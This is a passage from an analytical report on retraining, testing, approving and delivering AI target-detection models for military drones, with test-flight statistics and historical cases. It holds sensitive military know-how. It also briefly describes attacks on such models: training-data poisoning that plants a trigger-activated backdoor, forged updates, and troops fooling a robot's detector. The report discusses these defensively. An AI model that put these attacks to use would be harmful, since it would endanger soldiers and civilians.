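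The ministry runs two collections for training. The newer one, Brave1 Dataroom, opened in January 2026 and runs on software from the American company Palantir. *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine) describes ordinary and thermal pictures of aerial targets, including Shahed attack drones, that service members collected. Companies must pass a security check to use them. At first the Dataroom was open only to Ukrainian companies, according to *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026). By June more than 100 had access, according to *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine). The pictures help developers of interceptor drones, which chase other drones, but are little use for training a model to find a striped truck.

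Avengers Labs, the other collection, does cover ground targets. It holds more than 5 million labelled frames, mostly from Delta, showing tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and drones. A company can ask for pictures that suit its product, such as those taken from a particular height or with a particular type of camera. Pictures from a high-flying reconnaissance drone may not suit the model used on a low-flying attack drone, as Kateryna Bondar of CSIS explained in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*.

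Developers send their training code to the platform and get a trained model back, but they can't copy the pictures. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* quotes Yuriy Myronenko, by then the ministry's inspector general, on these restrictions. The restrictions protect details of Ukrainian operations, but they probably make faults harder to diagnose, since a developer would normally start by looking at the pictures the model got wrong.

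Allies have gained access to the data slowly. Ukraine announced in March 2026 that it would open the data to them, and signed an agreement with Britain on 24 August (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). On 25 September the British defence ministry was still inviting proposals from up to a dozen companies (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). Livingstone also reports that Ukraine anonymises the data and delays its release to protect soldiers still fighting. A British company that relies on the data will therefore get pictures of a new Russian tactic later than the units that filmed it.

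In November the ministry announced that it would merge the two collections. By then, according to *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей* on the trade site Компьютерное Обозрение, more than 130 companies had used the Dataroom to develop over 1,000 models for intercepting aerial targets. Denmark had also joined Britain in Avengers Labs. The merger should make it faster to turn combat video into updated software. But if the Shahed's appearance changes, many of those models could need separate retraining, even if everyone has the same new pictures.

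Private companies sell footage as well. In June 2026 Enabled Intelligence, a labelling company in Virginia, announced a collection of more than 500,000 hours of drone video from Ukraine. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, told DefenseScoop (*Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’*, 2026) that the footage was already labelled and available to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. Kant did not disclose who had filmed it.

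The number of hours is a poor measure of how useful the collection is for a repair. At 30 frames a second, 500,000 hours comes to 54 billion frames, and people are very unlikely to have drawn boxes on all of them. The 5 million labelled frames in Avengers Labs would fill only 46 hours of video. Even a very large collection from before June can't contain pictures of a countermeasure that appeared in July. An archive gives developers a good model to start from, but they still need new pictures for the repair.

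Russia seems to be worse organised. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that Russia still lacked a system like Delta and had relied on Western servers for storage. Samuel Bendett of CNA, an American research organisation, described a limited patchwork of systems, mostly at higher levels of command. Russian developers may therefore take longer to collect examples of a new Ukrainian tactic, even if they can retrain a model as fast as Ukrainian developers can.

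### What synthetic pictures can add

Developers can also generate pictures, either by adding stripes to images of ordinary trucks or by placing a computer model of a striped truck in different landscapes. Labeling them takes almost no extra work, because the software that makes each picture already has the truck's location.

Stein and colleagues used generated camouflage to recover about 44% of their detector's lost accuracy, a large gain for a method that needs no pictures of the enemy's actual camouflage. Some of the remaining loss probably came from differences between the generated and real camouflage.

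Stripes should be easier to generate than foliage, since they follow the truck's surface and don't change its outline. Thermal pictures are harder, because developers would need to know how the paint changes the truck's heat. Kant, who was selling real footage, argued correctly that simulation can't reproduce all of its weather, terrain and surprises. Developers can use both, training on generated pictures in the first few days and adding real ones as they come in.

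Developers also need real pictures to check the result, because a model can do very well on generated pictures of stripes and still miss real ones. The Avengers team keeps a separate set of test pictures, including tanks in unusual colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. Someone has to add pictures of each new tactic to that set, or the model's score will stay high after the enemy has changed camouflage.

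### Fine-tuning and the "thousands of images" estimate

Developers usually fine-tune the existing model rather than start again. They continue training its numbers θ on the new examples, typically in smaller steps so that θ stays close to values that already work. The model can already pick out wheels, edges and vehicle shapes, so it only has to learn that black and white stripes don't rule out a truck. Sometimes developers keep most of θ fixed and adjust only the last part of the model, which requires less computing and fewer examples.

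Bondar told Breaking Defense that most of Ukrainian companies' guidance algorithms began as free, publicly available models, which the companies then retrained on Ukrainian combat data. Bondar also said it had become possible to train useful models on "very small datasets", but did not give a number.

Humphreys's estimate that retraining would take thousands of images may therefore be too high for a first repair. Stein and colleagues' detector needed only 360 photographs to do well on uncamouflaged vehicles, though small, blurred trucks filmed from a drone probably require more. Thousands of frames may also show only a few dozen trucks. A few hundred varied pictures, with generated ones added, would probably improve the detector enough to be worthwhile, but making it reliable in all seasons and from all heights could well take thousands. Settling the question would require measuring accuracy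 on real striped trucks after training on 10, 100 and 1,000 different examples.

### Losing old skills

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at tasks it previously did well, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The model uses the same numbers θ for every kind of truck, so changing them to help with striped trucks may hurt with plain ones. If developers train only on striped trucks, the calculation doesn't penalise new mistakes on the others. Gleave and colleagues saw this forgetting in their simulated runner when they retrained it only against the contorted blocker.

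The usual remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones and minimise

(1 − w) × (average error on old examples) + w × (average error on new examples)

where w, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the new examples get. At w = 1 the model is free to forget, while near 0 it hardly learns the new tactic. Mixing helped the runner, but didn't fully restore its old skill.

How much forgetting a crew can accept depends on how often the enemy uses the new tactic. Suppose the invented detector, which finds 95% of ordinary trucks and 30% of repainted ones, is fine-tuned so that it finds 85% of repainted trucks but only 50% of ordinary ones. If the enemy has repainted 80% of his trucks, the new model finds 78% of the total, compared with 43% for the old one. But if the enemy notices and goes back to plain green, the new model finds only half. The two models do equally well when 45% of the trucks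 are repainted, and below that the old one is better. A crew that keeps both models can switch back to the old one if it notices that the enemy has gone back to green.

Fine-tuning can also create false alarms. Marijan worried, for example, that a system could mistake a civilian vehicle with a striped logo for a military truck. Adding training pictures of striped things that aren't military trucks should reduce these errors. Developers can collect such pictures without waiting for the enemy, if they think to do so.

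### Why small models are quicker to update

CSIS found that Ukrainian developers favoured several small models, each for a particular kind of footage, over one model for all footage. The small models were more accurate on their own kind of footage and ran on inexpensive chips. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module with a camera and a small computer for about $50 to $100.

A small model also takes less time to train. Suppose it needs 10 billion arithmetic operations to examine a picture, and about three times as many to learn from one. Fifty passes over 5,000 pictures then take 7.5 million billion operations. A computer that performs 10 trillion a second would finish in about 12 minutes. A model that needs 50 times as many operations would take more than 10 hours, and developers usually need several attempts. The difference is largest near the front, where computing power is limited.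 The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* describes plans to let soldiers and developers fine-tune models under those conditions.

The disadvantage of small models is that one new tactic can require retraining many of them. If a company has separate models for daylight, thermal and high-altitude pictures, it may have to collect and label pictures of striped trucks for each one. A larger model could learn from all three collections at once. Small models probably save the most time when the tactic affects only one type of drone or one part of the front.

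### What automation has shortened so far

Models have helped people label pictures since early in the war, and the Avengers team built some to assist its analysts. A model proposes boxes and a person corrects them, which is quicker than drawing each one. This saves the least time when the countermeasure is new, because the model proposes no box for a truck it can't detect, and a person used to correcting boxes may overlook the truck too. Tracking software partly solves this problem, because once someone draws one box, it can follow the truck through the rest of the video and label hundreds of frames, though most will be nearly identical.

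The clearest reported reduction in repair time comes from the US Navy's mine-hunting robots. Their task is easier than finding trucks in Ukraine because the robots usually return with their recordings and a mine doesn't change its appearance from week to week. *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles* (Taylor, 2024) relays an official's account of the old method for the Lionfish underwater robot. Operators removed the robot's software and mailed it to engineers, who sent it back six months later.

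Commercial tools cut the time needed for updates from six months to a few days, according to a Defense Innovation Unit finding reported by Verdict. In May, Stone (2026) reported for Reuters on a contract worth up to $100 million for one supplier, Domino Data Lab, whose software is meant to teach underwater drones to recognize new types of mine within days. The Navy wanted it for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz. The software also lets the Navy monitor how its models perform in the field, according to Marine Link, so it should help the Navy notice failures too.

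A reduction from months to days is plausible, given how slow the old method was. But the figures come from the Navy and its suppliers, and they don't include the number of new examples or the accuracy after an update. Much of the time saved may have come from no longer sending software by post.

AI coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, could take over some of the remaining engineering, such as converting files, starting training runs and comparing the results. Neither CSIS nor the Ukrainian ministry says they have made repairs faster. They are likely to save only limited time overall as long as the slow part is finding enough striped trucks to photograph.

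## Testing, approving and delivering the update

Before a drone crew can use a model retrained to find striped trucks, somebody must test it, approve it and load it into the drones. Air forces have done similar work for decades to update their aircraft's mission data files, which are libraries of known radars.

### From a recorded signal to a new mission data file

Suppose a fighter on patrol picks up a radar signal that matches nothing in its mission data file. Its receiver measures and records the signal's frequency, pulse length and the gap between pulses. *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in December 2024, describes how the US Air Force responds. After the aircraft lands, its unit sends the recordings to a reprogramming centre in the United States, where engineers work out what has changed and whether it justifies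 an update. If it does, they rewrite part of the file and send the new version to the squadrons.

A new entry has to match the new radar and no other. Suppose the new radar's pulses come 900 to 1,000 microseconds apart, while those of a friendly radar on similar frequencies come 980 to 1,100 microseconds apart. A signal with a gap of 990 microseconds fits both entries, so the engineers have to narrow one entry or add another feature that distinguishes the two radars.

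The engineers then test the file by feeding imitation radar signals into a copy of the aircraft's equipment. They check that the equipment identifies the new radar correctly and still recognises the old ones, and test flights may follow. For the F-35 fighter, a laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida combines several files into a "mission data load", which also controls how the aircraft's sensors search. The laboratory makes one load for each major region of the world and another for testing and training.

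The laboratory has had trouble simulating a crowded battlefield. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, reported for fiscal year 2020 that each of the laboratory's two test lines had eight high-quality channels for generating radar signals. A 2014 study for the F-35 programme had recommended 16 to 20. The programme had also recently reduced or ended its funding for test flights of new loads, leaving only laboratory tests, which DOT&E considered inadequate.

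Somebody must also decide how much checking is enough. In *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming*, an Air Force article from March 2023, Aronson describes a "risk matrix" that one squadron had been trying out in exercises. It is meant to show commanders what risk they accept if they take a file sooner, with less review, so that they can weigh it against the risk of flying with the old file.

### How long the Air Force takes

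The Air Force set up the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing in June 2021, partly to speed up this work. The wing's *Our Mission* page lists emergency reprogramming of combat aircraft among its wartime duties. In 2023 its commander, Colonel Joshua Koslov, told reporters that the Air Force updated F-15s and B-52s every three months and that his "moonshot" was to do it in three hours. In that time, a front-line unit would have to send in its data, and the wing's specialists and software would have to analyse it, work out a response and write new files in a different format for each kind of aircraft (Breaking Defense, 2023).

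The published times are much longer than three hours. NAVAIR (2024), the US Navy's aviation command, says an F-35 mission data file typically takes three months. When the carrier Abraham Lincoln had to leave early for the Middle East, a joint Navy and Air Force team finished the file for its F-35 squadron in six weeks. The three months cover intelligence updates, corrections and design improvements, so a single urgent entry should take less time. But Koslov's successor, Colonel Larry Fenner, declined in December 2024 to say how long the wing's cycle took.

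Fenner gave more detail in Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025), saying that the wing had halved the time for reprogramming waveforms in some cases. Waveforms are the signals that the Air Force transmits to disrupt enemy equipment, so reprogramming them is a different job from updating the library of threats. Fenner didn't say how long the work took before, so it could still take weeks.

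DefenseScoop's *Air Force spectrum wing activates new unit* describes a detachment that provides "24-hour contingency" reprogramming. The phrase most likely means that its staff are available around the clock, and doesn't show that they can finish an update in a day.

Specialists need extra time to understand unfamiliar equipment before they can start on the file. When the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing prepared electronic-warfare data for Ukraine's F-16s, its specialists needed two weeks to understand the system, even with data from Denmark and Norway. They then travelled to a partner country's laboratory to develop and test the file, according to the wing's *Dominate the spectrum*. The squadron's director called this pace "unheard of".

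The F-35's record was worse a decade ago. In its fiscal year 2017 report, DOT&E expected the first verified load for a new version of the aircraft's software to take 12 to 15 months, with loads for other regions following about three months apart. In a 2016 exercise that simulated an urgent request, the laboratory needed twice the working hours allowed by the Air Force standard. The testers blamed missing hardware, analysis tools that weren't designed for operational use, and the lack of a quick way to find ambiguities like the one between the two invented radars. The laboratory has since received better tools and more signal generators, so these figures are a poor guide to its current speed.

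In 2024, Fenner mainly asked for software to pick out unusual signals from the recordings. He had looked at several products but was "not sold yet". He also wanted aircraft to flag such signals in flight, so that engineers could start work before the aircraft landed. Fenner could only recommend a tool, because his wing doesn't buy its own.

### Why a retrained model is harder to check

Adding an entry to a library of a thousand doesn't change the existing ones. A specialist can read the new entry, and a program can check it for overlaps with every old one.

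Retraining doesn't leave the rest of a model alone. If it changes the model's numbers θ by a small amount Δ, the output for any picture x changes by roughly

f(x, θ + Δ) − f(x, θ) ≈ ∇f(x, θ) · Δ

where ∇f(x, θ) lists how sensitive that output is to each number. The change is zero only if the output doesn't depend on the numbers that moved, or if their effects happen to cancel out. Keeping most of θ fixed and retraining only the last part of the model doesn't solve this, since every picture passes through the last part. Developers who have taught the model about striped trucks can't read off a list of the other objects it now labels differently. They have to test it on those objects.

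*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written largely by staff of the Pentagon's AI office, treats retraining as a modification that has to be managed. It calls for controls to ensure that each system runs only the correct version, and for a new assessment after any major change. It also points out that nobody can test a modern machine-learning model under all conditions.

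Programmers can read all the code in ordinary software, but they can still break working functions without noticing, as happened with the F-35. According to *F-35 Lightning II*, in DOT&E's March 2026 report, testers wrote 17 deficiency reports in a year on one version of the aircraft's main software, six of them in the most serious category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E took this as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing (checks that a change has not broken what worked before). The programme had planned three test builds of this version and needed at least 13. More than 45 months after the first test flight, it still hadn't released the software to squadrons. The F-35 is far more complicated than an attack drone, though, and these problems were in its main software rather than its mission data.

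Electronic warfare systems are also starting to use trained models. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, reported a test flight in which a model helped identify the sources of radio and radar signals. Engineers then used an automated tool to label new sources, retrained the model within minutes and loaded it for the next flight. The company didn't say how well the updated model still recognised the old sources.

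TWZ's *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses* reports that the pilot in the test saw the existing system's identifications alongside the new one's. This was a useful safeguard, because a bad update would have added wrong information without removing what the pilot already had. A cheap drone may not have enough computing power to run two models, and a drone without a radio has nobody to compare the two models' answers.

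### Why 300 trials take six days

Suppose a commander wants to be 95% confident that an updated robot makes a certain dangerous mistake, such as attacking outside its assigned area, in fewer than 1% of flights. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of n independent flights without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ. The testers need enough flights to push this below 5%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That makes 299 flights, or about 300, all without a failure. At 50 a day they take six days. The number of flights needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure-rate limit, so a 5% limit needs about 60 flights and a 0.1% limit about 3,000.

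A robot has to fail much less often than the limit allows to have a good chance of passing. One that fails in 0.5% of flights, half the permitted rate, gets through 299 flights without a failure only 22% of the time. At 0.1%, it passes 74% of the time. The testers could allow one failure, but they would then need 473 flights, which would take nine and a half days.

Repeating the test after each failure also makes it more likely that an inadequate robot will eventually pass by luck. A robot with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing by luck in each test. If the developers make an ineffective change after each failure and test again, the robot has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The testers should therefore report the failed attempts along with the successful one.

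The test flights also have to resemble those the robot will make in combat. If one test flight in ten is at night, a robot that fails 8% of the time at night and never by day has an overall failure rate of 0.8%, which is within the limit. It would be certified but unsafe for a unit that flies mostly at night. Testing day, night, snow and fog separately to the same standard would take about 1,200 flights, or 24 days.

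Testers can do some of this work much faster on a computer. In a regression test of a detector, they can run the old and new models on thousands of stored pictures in minutes and list every vehicle that only the old one found. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in detection from 95% to 90%, they need pictures of about 430 different trucks, according to the standard formula for comparing two separate samples. They usually need fewer if they run both models on the same pictures. Developers can collect these pictures before the enemy changes anything. Stored pictures won't show whether the new model makes the drone's computer overheat or respond too slowly, so testers still need some flights.

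More test ranges also shorten the wait. Six ranges that each handle 50 flights a day could complete 300 between them, if the army has enough drones and staff. Engineers can also reduce the amount of testing by separating the software they change from the software that must stay the same. Air Force Reserve Command quotes Major Cameron Jones, an F-22 test pilot, on a project that separates new software from the systems that keep the aircraft safely in the air. Jones said the team could make changes "in a matter of hours instead of months". On a drone, a rule that prevents any attack beyond a fixed boundary can be kept outside the model, so that retraining the model does not change the rule. Testers then mainly need to confirm that the rule still works, although it does not stop the model from mislabelling objects inside the boundary.

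An army could instead give the update to a few crews first. If ten crews each fly ten missions a day, they complete 300 missions under real conditions in three days. But the crews may not notice every failure, and any dangerous mistake happens in combat instead of on a test range.

### What US rules ask for

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. As quoted in the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), it requires the head of DOT&E to evaluate whether the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that the office oversees have met standards for rigorous testing. Test conditions must be realistic and include "potential adversary action", so a test against ordinary trucks in plain view would not be enough.

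The 2023 directive also requires a weapon to go through testing and evaluation again if its operating state changes, for instance through machine learning. The new tests must show that the weapon has kept its safety features and still works as intended. Retraining a model to recognise striped trucks changes what the weapon may attack, so the requirement very likely applies. The directive sets no number of trials and no deadline, and the responsible officials decide how much retesting a small update needs.

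The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 puts much more weight on speed. It calls for the department to have the latest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and says the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. The 30-day target sets no deadline for repairing a drone's detector, but the general preference for speed could still influence an official choosing between 60 test flights and 300.

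### The Australian proposal

In the *Australian Army Journal*, West and colleagues propose a system for updating robots between engagements. The army could produce, check and deliver an update within 24 to 72 hours, and ideally within 24 to 48. They consider learning during an engagement unrealistic with current technology.

To speed up approval, senior officials would set limits in advance on the types of model, the inputs and the mission settings that a unit may change. Specialists in the field could make changes within those limits after testing them on local equipment or in a simulation. Contracts would require manufacturers to let the army load new software without recertifying the whole robot.

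Under one proposal, a dedicated support unit would handle the updates and could issue them as often as daily. It would include AI technicians, robotics engineers and software specialists. The proposed unit is modelled on Australia's Joint Electronic Warfare Operational Support Unit, which already produces mission data files for deployed aircraft.

West and colleagues find five gaps in the current Australian forces. No unit has the job of changing robots' software in the field, and the forces have no uniformed posts for people who could build or retrain the models. Much of the robots' data is in formats or on networks that units can't use. A team that finds a fault usually can't correct it without starting a multi-stage certification process. Military doctrine doesn't cover who may change a robot's behaviour between missions, or how.

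The proposal identifies real obstacles, but its 72-hour timetable leaves little time for flight tests. Even if testing took all three days, 50 flights a day would give only 150 flights. If none failed, the testers could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about 2%. After one day, they could be equally confident only that it was below 5.8%. The army would have to add test ranges, rely on simulation, or accept more risk than it does in peacetime.

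Limits set in advance also work better for some changes than for others. An official who approves a maximum speed or a boundary on the map knows what the robot can do, but one who approves a type of model knows much less, since two models of the same type can label the same truck differently. The electronic-warfare unit is a good precedent for organising the work, but not for checking retrained models.

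West and colleagues are also too confident about what an update would achieve. They argue that the Marines who fooled the Squad X robot would not have had the same success on later days if its developers had retrained it on the new data. Retraining would probably have made the somersaults and cardboard boxes less effective. In the Go experiments, however, a new attacker found another weakness after each round of retraining. The Marines could presumably also have found new tricks, since they had already thought of posing as a fir tree.

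### Changes made by units and makers in Ukraine

Ukrainian units and manufacturers often change drones directly, as they did with satellite terminals and new radio frequencies. So the people who see a problem can often fix it themselves, or call someone who can, without waiting for a central laboratory.

West and colleagues warn that such arrangements can skip quality checks and leave units with different versions of the same robot. Their example, the story of the 2022 repair, is unsupported, but the risks are plausible. If a drone has five optional changes and each unit chooses its own, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, and testing one doesn't show that the other 31 work.

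Mixed versions also make it harder to tell whether a repair has worked. Suppose drones with the updated model hit 75% of their targets, drones with the old one hit 15%, and half of a unit's drones have the update. The unit's overall hit rate is 45%. An officer who doesn't know which version each drone had can't tell whether the repair works well but has reached only half the drones, or works poorly and has reached them all. Recording each drone's version before launch solves this and takes little effort.

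No one has published a count of how often field changes in Ukraine fail, or how often central testing would have caught the fault. The case for letting units act alone is strong for a new radio frequency, because an operator can check the link before launch and the worst likely result is a lost drone. A change to what a drone attacks is more dangerous, because a mistake may harm civilians or the unit's own soldiers. It would make sense to let units change radios freely but require a regression test for any new targeting model. Ukraine's Avengers team already keeps a set of test pictures that could be used for this test.

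### Software that only the manufacturer can change

Some units can't make even a simple change because the manufacturer controls the software. West and colleagues give the example of an anti-drone jammer whose frequency and power settings nobody in the field can alter. If the enemy switches its drones to another frequency, the jammer is useless until the manufacturer updates it. West and colleagues want the Australian forces to own the update tools and refuse closed designs that prevent such changes.

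Control by the manufacturer can also hide faults. F-35 pilots sometimes have to restart the aircraft's mission systems in flight. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, in its fiscal year 2024 report, only proprietary tools used by the contractor's engineers could identify these restarts, and the usual maintenance records did not include them. An army in that position depends on the company to learn how often its equipment fails.

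Manufacturers have reasons to keep control of the software, since they know it best and a single official version avoids the 32 combinations. Armies can get most of the benefit of open designs without seeing all the code if the contract lets them load a new model, change specified settings and read the robot's records.

### Getting the update into the robots

An enemy who got a false update into a drone could disable it or make it attack the wrong target. The usual protection is a digital signature. The developer's computer calculates a short code from the file and signs that code with a secret key. The drone checks the signature with a matching public key and rejects the file if anyone has altered it. The drone should also check the version number, or an enemy could send it an old update that carries a genuine signature. If the enemy went back to plain green trucks and crews wanted to return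 to an earlier model, they would then need a newly signed copy of it.

A signed file can still be faulty, because the signature shows only who approved it. The National Academies report warns that an enemy may tamper with training data, including the data used for retraining, so that the model behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger. A regression test will probably miss this, because testers can't try every possible trigger. The report recommends restricting access to the data and monitoring the model in use.

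The facility that makes the updates is an obvious target because one corrupted file could reach every aircraft or drone that uses it. DOT&E reported that testers began a security assessment of the F-35 reprogramming laboratory in fiscal year 2024. It also warned that more frequent software updates were straining security testing teams, and that the military would field some functions without full security testing until it had more testers.

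Jamming and poor links slow delivery. A small model with 10 million numbers, each stored in two bytes, fills 20 megabytes. A good connection at 10 megabits a second carries that in 16 seconds, but a weak link at 10 kilobits a second takes almost four and a half hours. If the developers changed only the last twentieth of the model, they could send just that part over the weak link in about 13 minutes, but the drone would need to have the exact version of the model that they had changed.

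Larger platforms are easier to update. A warship has satellite links, plenty of power and a trained crew. Lockheed Martin says it sent software updates over the air to US Navy ships in the Red Sea to help them counter drones and missiles. Aronson reports that the Air Force has tried sending mission data files for aircraft over both commercial and government networks, which gives it a second route if one fails.

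The last step in updating a cheap attack drone is usually to load the file by cable or memory card. If a brigade has 600 drones in store and each takes five minutes to update, the work takes one person 50 hours, or five people 10 hours. Drones at forward positions take longer, because somebody has to carry the file there on roads under attack or wait for a usable connection. In the meantime, some crews will launch drones with the old model, and the repair is not complete until every drone with that model has been updated or used up.

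## What a delay costs in effectiveness and risk

Until an update arrives, a crew's drones may miss targets they used to hit, or attack things they shouldn't. Missed targets waste drones and spare enemy trucks, while wrong attacks can kill civilians or friendly soldiers. A simple model gives a rough estimate of the losses from missed targets. Wrong attacks need separate treatment because a commander can often stop them long before anyone repairs the software.

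### Average success

Suppose a drone hits its target with probability H when its software is current and L when a countermeasure has beaten it. A new countermeasure appears every T days, and each repair takes R days. The countermeasure then works for R days out of every T, or all the time if the repair takes longer than the interval, so the average success rate is

H − (H − L) × min(R/T, 1)

This example uses H = 0.75 and L = 0.15, again from CSIS's estimates, and T = 60 days. A 3-day repair gives an average success rate of 0.72, or about 1.4 drones per hit. A 20-day repair gives 0.55, or about 1.8 drones per hit, and a 60-day repair gives 0.15, or about 6.7.

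A unit that launches 100 drones a day loses 60 hits for each day of delay until the next countermeasure arrives. The 60-day interval between countermeasures is a guess within the published range of weeks to months. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes both sides in Ukraine as introducing new uncrewed systems and countermeasures at unprecedented speed, so the true interval may be shorter. If it is 30 days, a 20-day repair gives an average hit rate of only 0.35.

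### What happens when the assumptions change

In the model, crews launch the same number of drones every day and each repair is complete. Countermeasures arrive on schedule, work everywhere at once and never return. The table shows the average success rate when one of these assumptions changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | 3-day repair | 20-day repair | 60-day repair |
|---|---|---|---|
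| Basic model | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Countermeasures arrive at random, every 60 days on average | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Each countermeasure takes 30 days to spread | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| The enemy needs 40 days to beat each repair | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Each repair recovers only 44% of the lost success | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

When countermeasures arrive at random, some of their effects overlap. The share of time lost is then 1 − exp(−R/T) instead of R/T, so even a crew that needs 60 days for a repair has some days when no countermeasure is in effect. A countermeasure that spreads gradually does little damage at first, so the last days of a delay do the most damage. If the enemy starts looking for a new countermeasure only after a repair has defeated the old one, faster repairs also bring the next countermeasure sooner, and they help a little less than the basic model suggests.

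If repairs are quick, whether they are complete matters more than any of this. The 44% is the share of lost accuracy that Stein and colleagues recovered with generated camouflage. They measured detection, not hits, so the figure is only a placeholder here. If a partial repair recovers 44% and arrives on day 3, a complete repair is better as long as it takes less than about 35 days. Crews can also load the partial repair on day 3 and the complete one on day 20, which gives an average of 0.62.

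The assumption of steady use is also questionable, because a unit that has to hit the same number of trucks every day launches more drones when they work badly. If the repair takes 20 days, the unit uses 3.1 drones per hit instead of 1.8.

Old countermeasures can work again if retraining leaves a model unable to recognise them. Suppose the enemy introduces a new disguise on day 0, the repair takes 20 days, and on day 30 the enemy returns to an old disguise that the new model no longer recognises. Average success over the 60 days is 0.52 if the crew kept the earlier model and can reload it in three days, but 0.35 if developers need another 20 days.

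An average also doesn't account for timing. An enemy who has found a good countermeasure may save it for an offensive, when 20 bad days would do the defender much more harm than usual.

### Earlier races between measures and countermeasures

One of the best-recorded races of this kind took place over the Bay of Biscay, which German submarines (U-boats) crossed between French ports and the Atlantic. British aircraft hunted them with radar, and the Germans fitted receivers that detected the radar in time for crews to dive. For each month of 1942 and 1943, McCue (1990), in *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay*, divided the number of sightings by the flying hours and by the density of U-boats to get the area the aircraft effectively searched per hour.

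After removing seasonal effects, McCue estimated the average response to a single innovation. A new British radar raised the search rate immediately, but the gain disappeared within one to two months. The rate then rose and fell in progressively smaller swings. Together, the two sides introduced an innovation about every five months. Despite German countermeasures, the aircraft almost always searched more effectively than they had before night flights with radar began.

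The search rate sometimes recovered before any new British equipment arrived, which the simple model doesn't allow for. McCue suggests that people may have grown overconfident in new equipment or stopped following new orders. The German command never withdrew its order to stay submerged as much as possible, but had to repeat it. In a drone war, L might rise gradually without a repair if truck crews become careless with their netting. The evidence for the five-month rhythm is weak because it rests on only 24 monthly figures and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

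The Germans took much longer to answer the Allies' 10-centimetre radar, which entered service in early 1943. According to a US Navy analysis, *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures*, German forces captured a British set intact at Rotterdam that March, and scientists soon worked out how it functioned. But the Germans first suspected that aircraft were finding U-boats with an infrared detector, then decided that they were homing in on the U-boats' warning receivers and banned the receivers. The U-boat command did not realise until September that aircraft were using the new radar against its boats. Effective receivers took about another six months, roughly as long as it had taken to identify the threat after the set was captured.

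Mathematical models of other contests differ on where such a race leads. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), on cybersecurity, finds that attacker and defender settle into a costly steady state if there is one point of attack and each side adjusts in small enough steps. Drone developers tend to adjust in large steps, with a new model every few weeks, so the simple mathematical model, in which good and bad periods alternate, seems more realistic for them.

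*Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (2011) examines the days on which insurgents killed soldiers in provinces of Iraq and Afghanistan. The nth interval between such days roughly follows

τₙ = τ₁ × n^(−b)

where τ₁ is the first interval and b depends on τ₁. If b is positive, the attacks come faster and faster. Nobody has shown that countermeasures against drones follow this curve, but it shows why a fixed T could mislead. With a first interval of 60 days and an invented b of 0.5, the fourth interval is 30 days. A unit that still needs 20 days for a repair would see its average success fall from 0.55 to 0.35 without having become any slower.

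Losses may also compound. *Mathematical modelling of decision cycles in a competitive environment with neutral parties* (2022) adds decision-making to equations for two competing forces and finds thresholds that determine whether one side succeeds. In the simple drone model, a truck that gets through has no effect on the next day's fighting, but a real truck delivers ammunition. A slightly longer delay could therefore matter a great deal to a force already close to losing.

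### The Patriot fix that arrived a day late

A software delay proved fatal in the 1991 Gulf War, when a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, traces how the failure happened and gives the timetable of the delay.

The Patriot's computer lost a little precision each time it converted its clock reading for a calculation, and the error grew with the time since the last restart. After eight hours it was about 0.03 seconds, which shifted the area where the radar looked for a Scud by 55 metres. After about 20 hours the radar would be looking in the wrong place. On 11 February, Israeli users, who recorded their batteries' performance, sent the US Army data showing the shift. American commanders had decided against using recorders, fearing these might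 shut the system down.

The Army released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. On 25 February, when the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, a Scud struck a barracks there, killing 28 American soldiers a day before the corrected software arrived.

The fix arrived 15 days after the data. Development took five days and delivery took ten, which officials blamed on the difficulty of arranging air and ground transport in wartime. From the start, crews could have reset the clock by restarting the computer every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds. Telling them how many hours it could safely run between restarts might therefore have saved the soldiers before the software arrived. The case illustrates the harm a late repair can do, but it is not evidence of how often enemy tactics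 make repairs necessary, because the fault came from running the system in a way its designers had not expected rather than from an Iraqi countermeasure.

### One flaw in every robot

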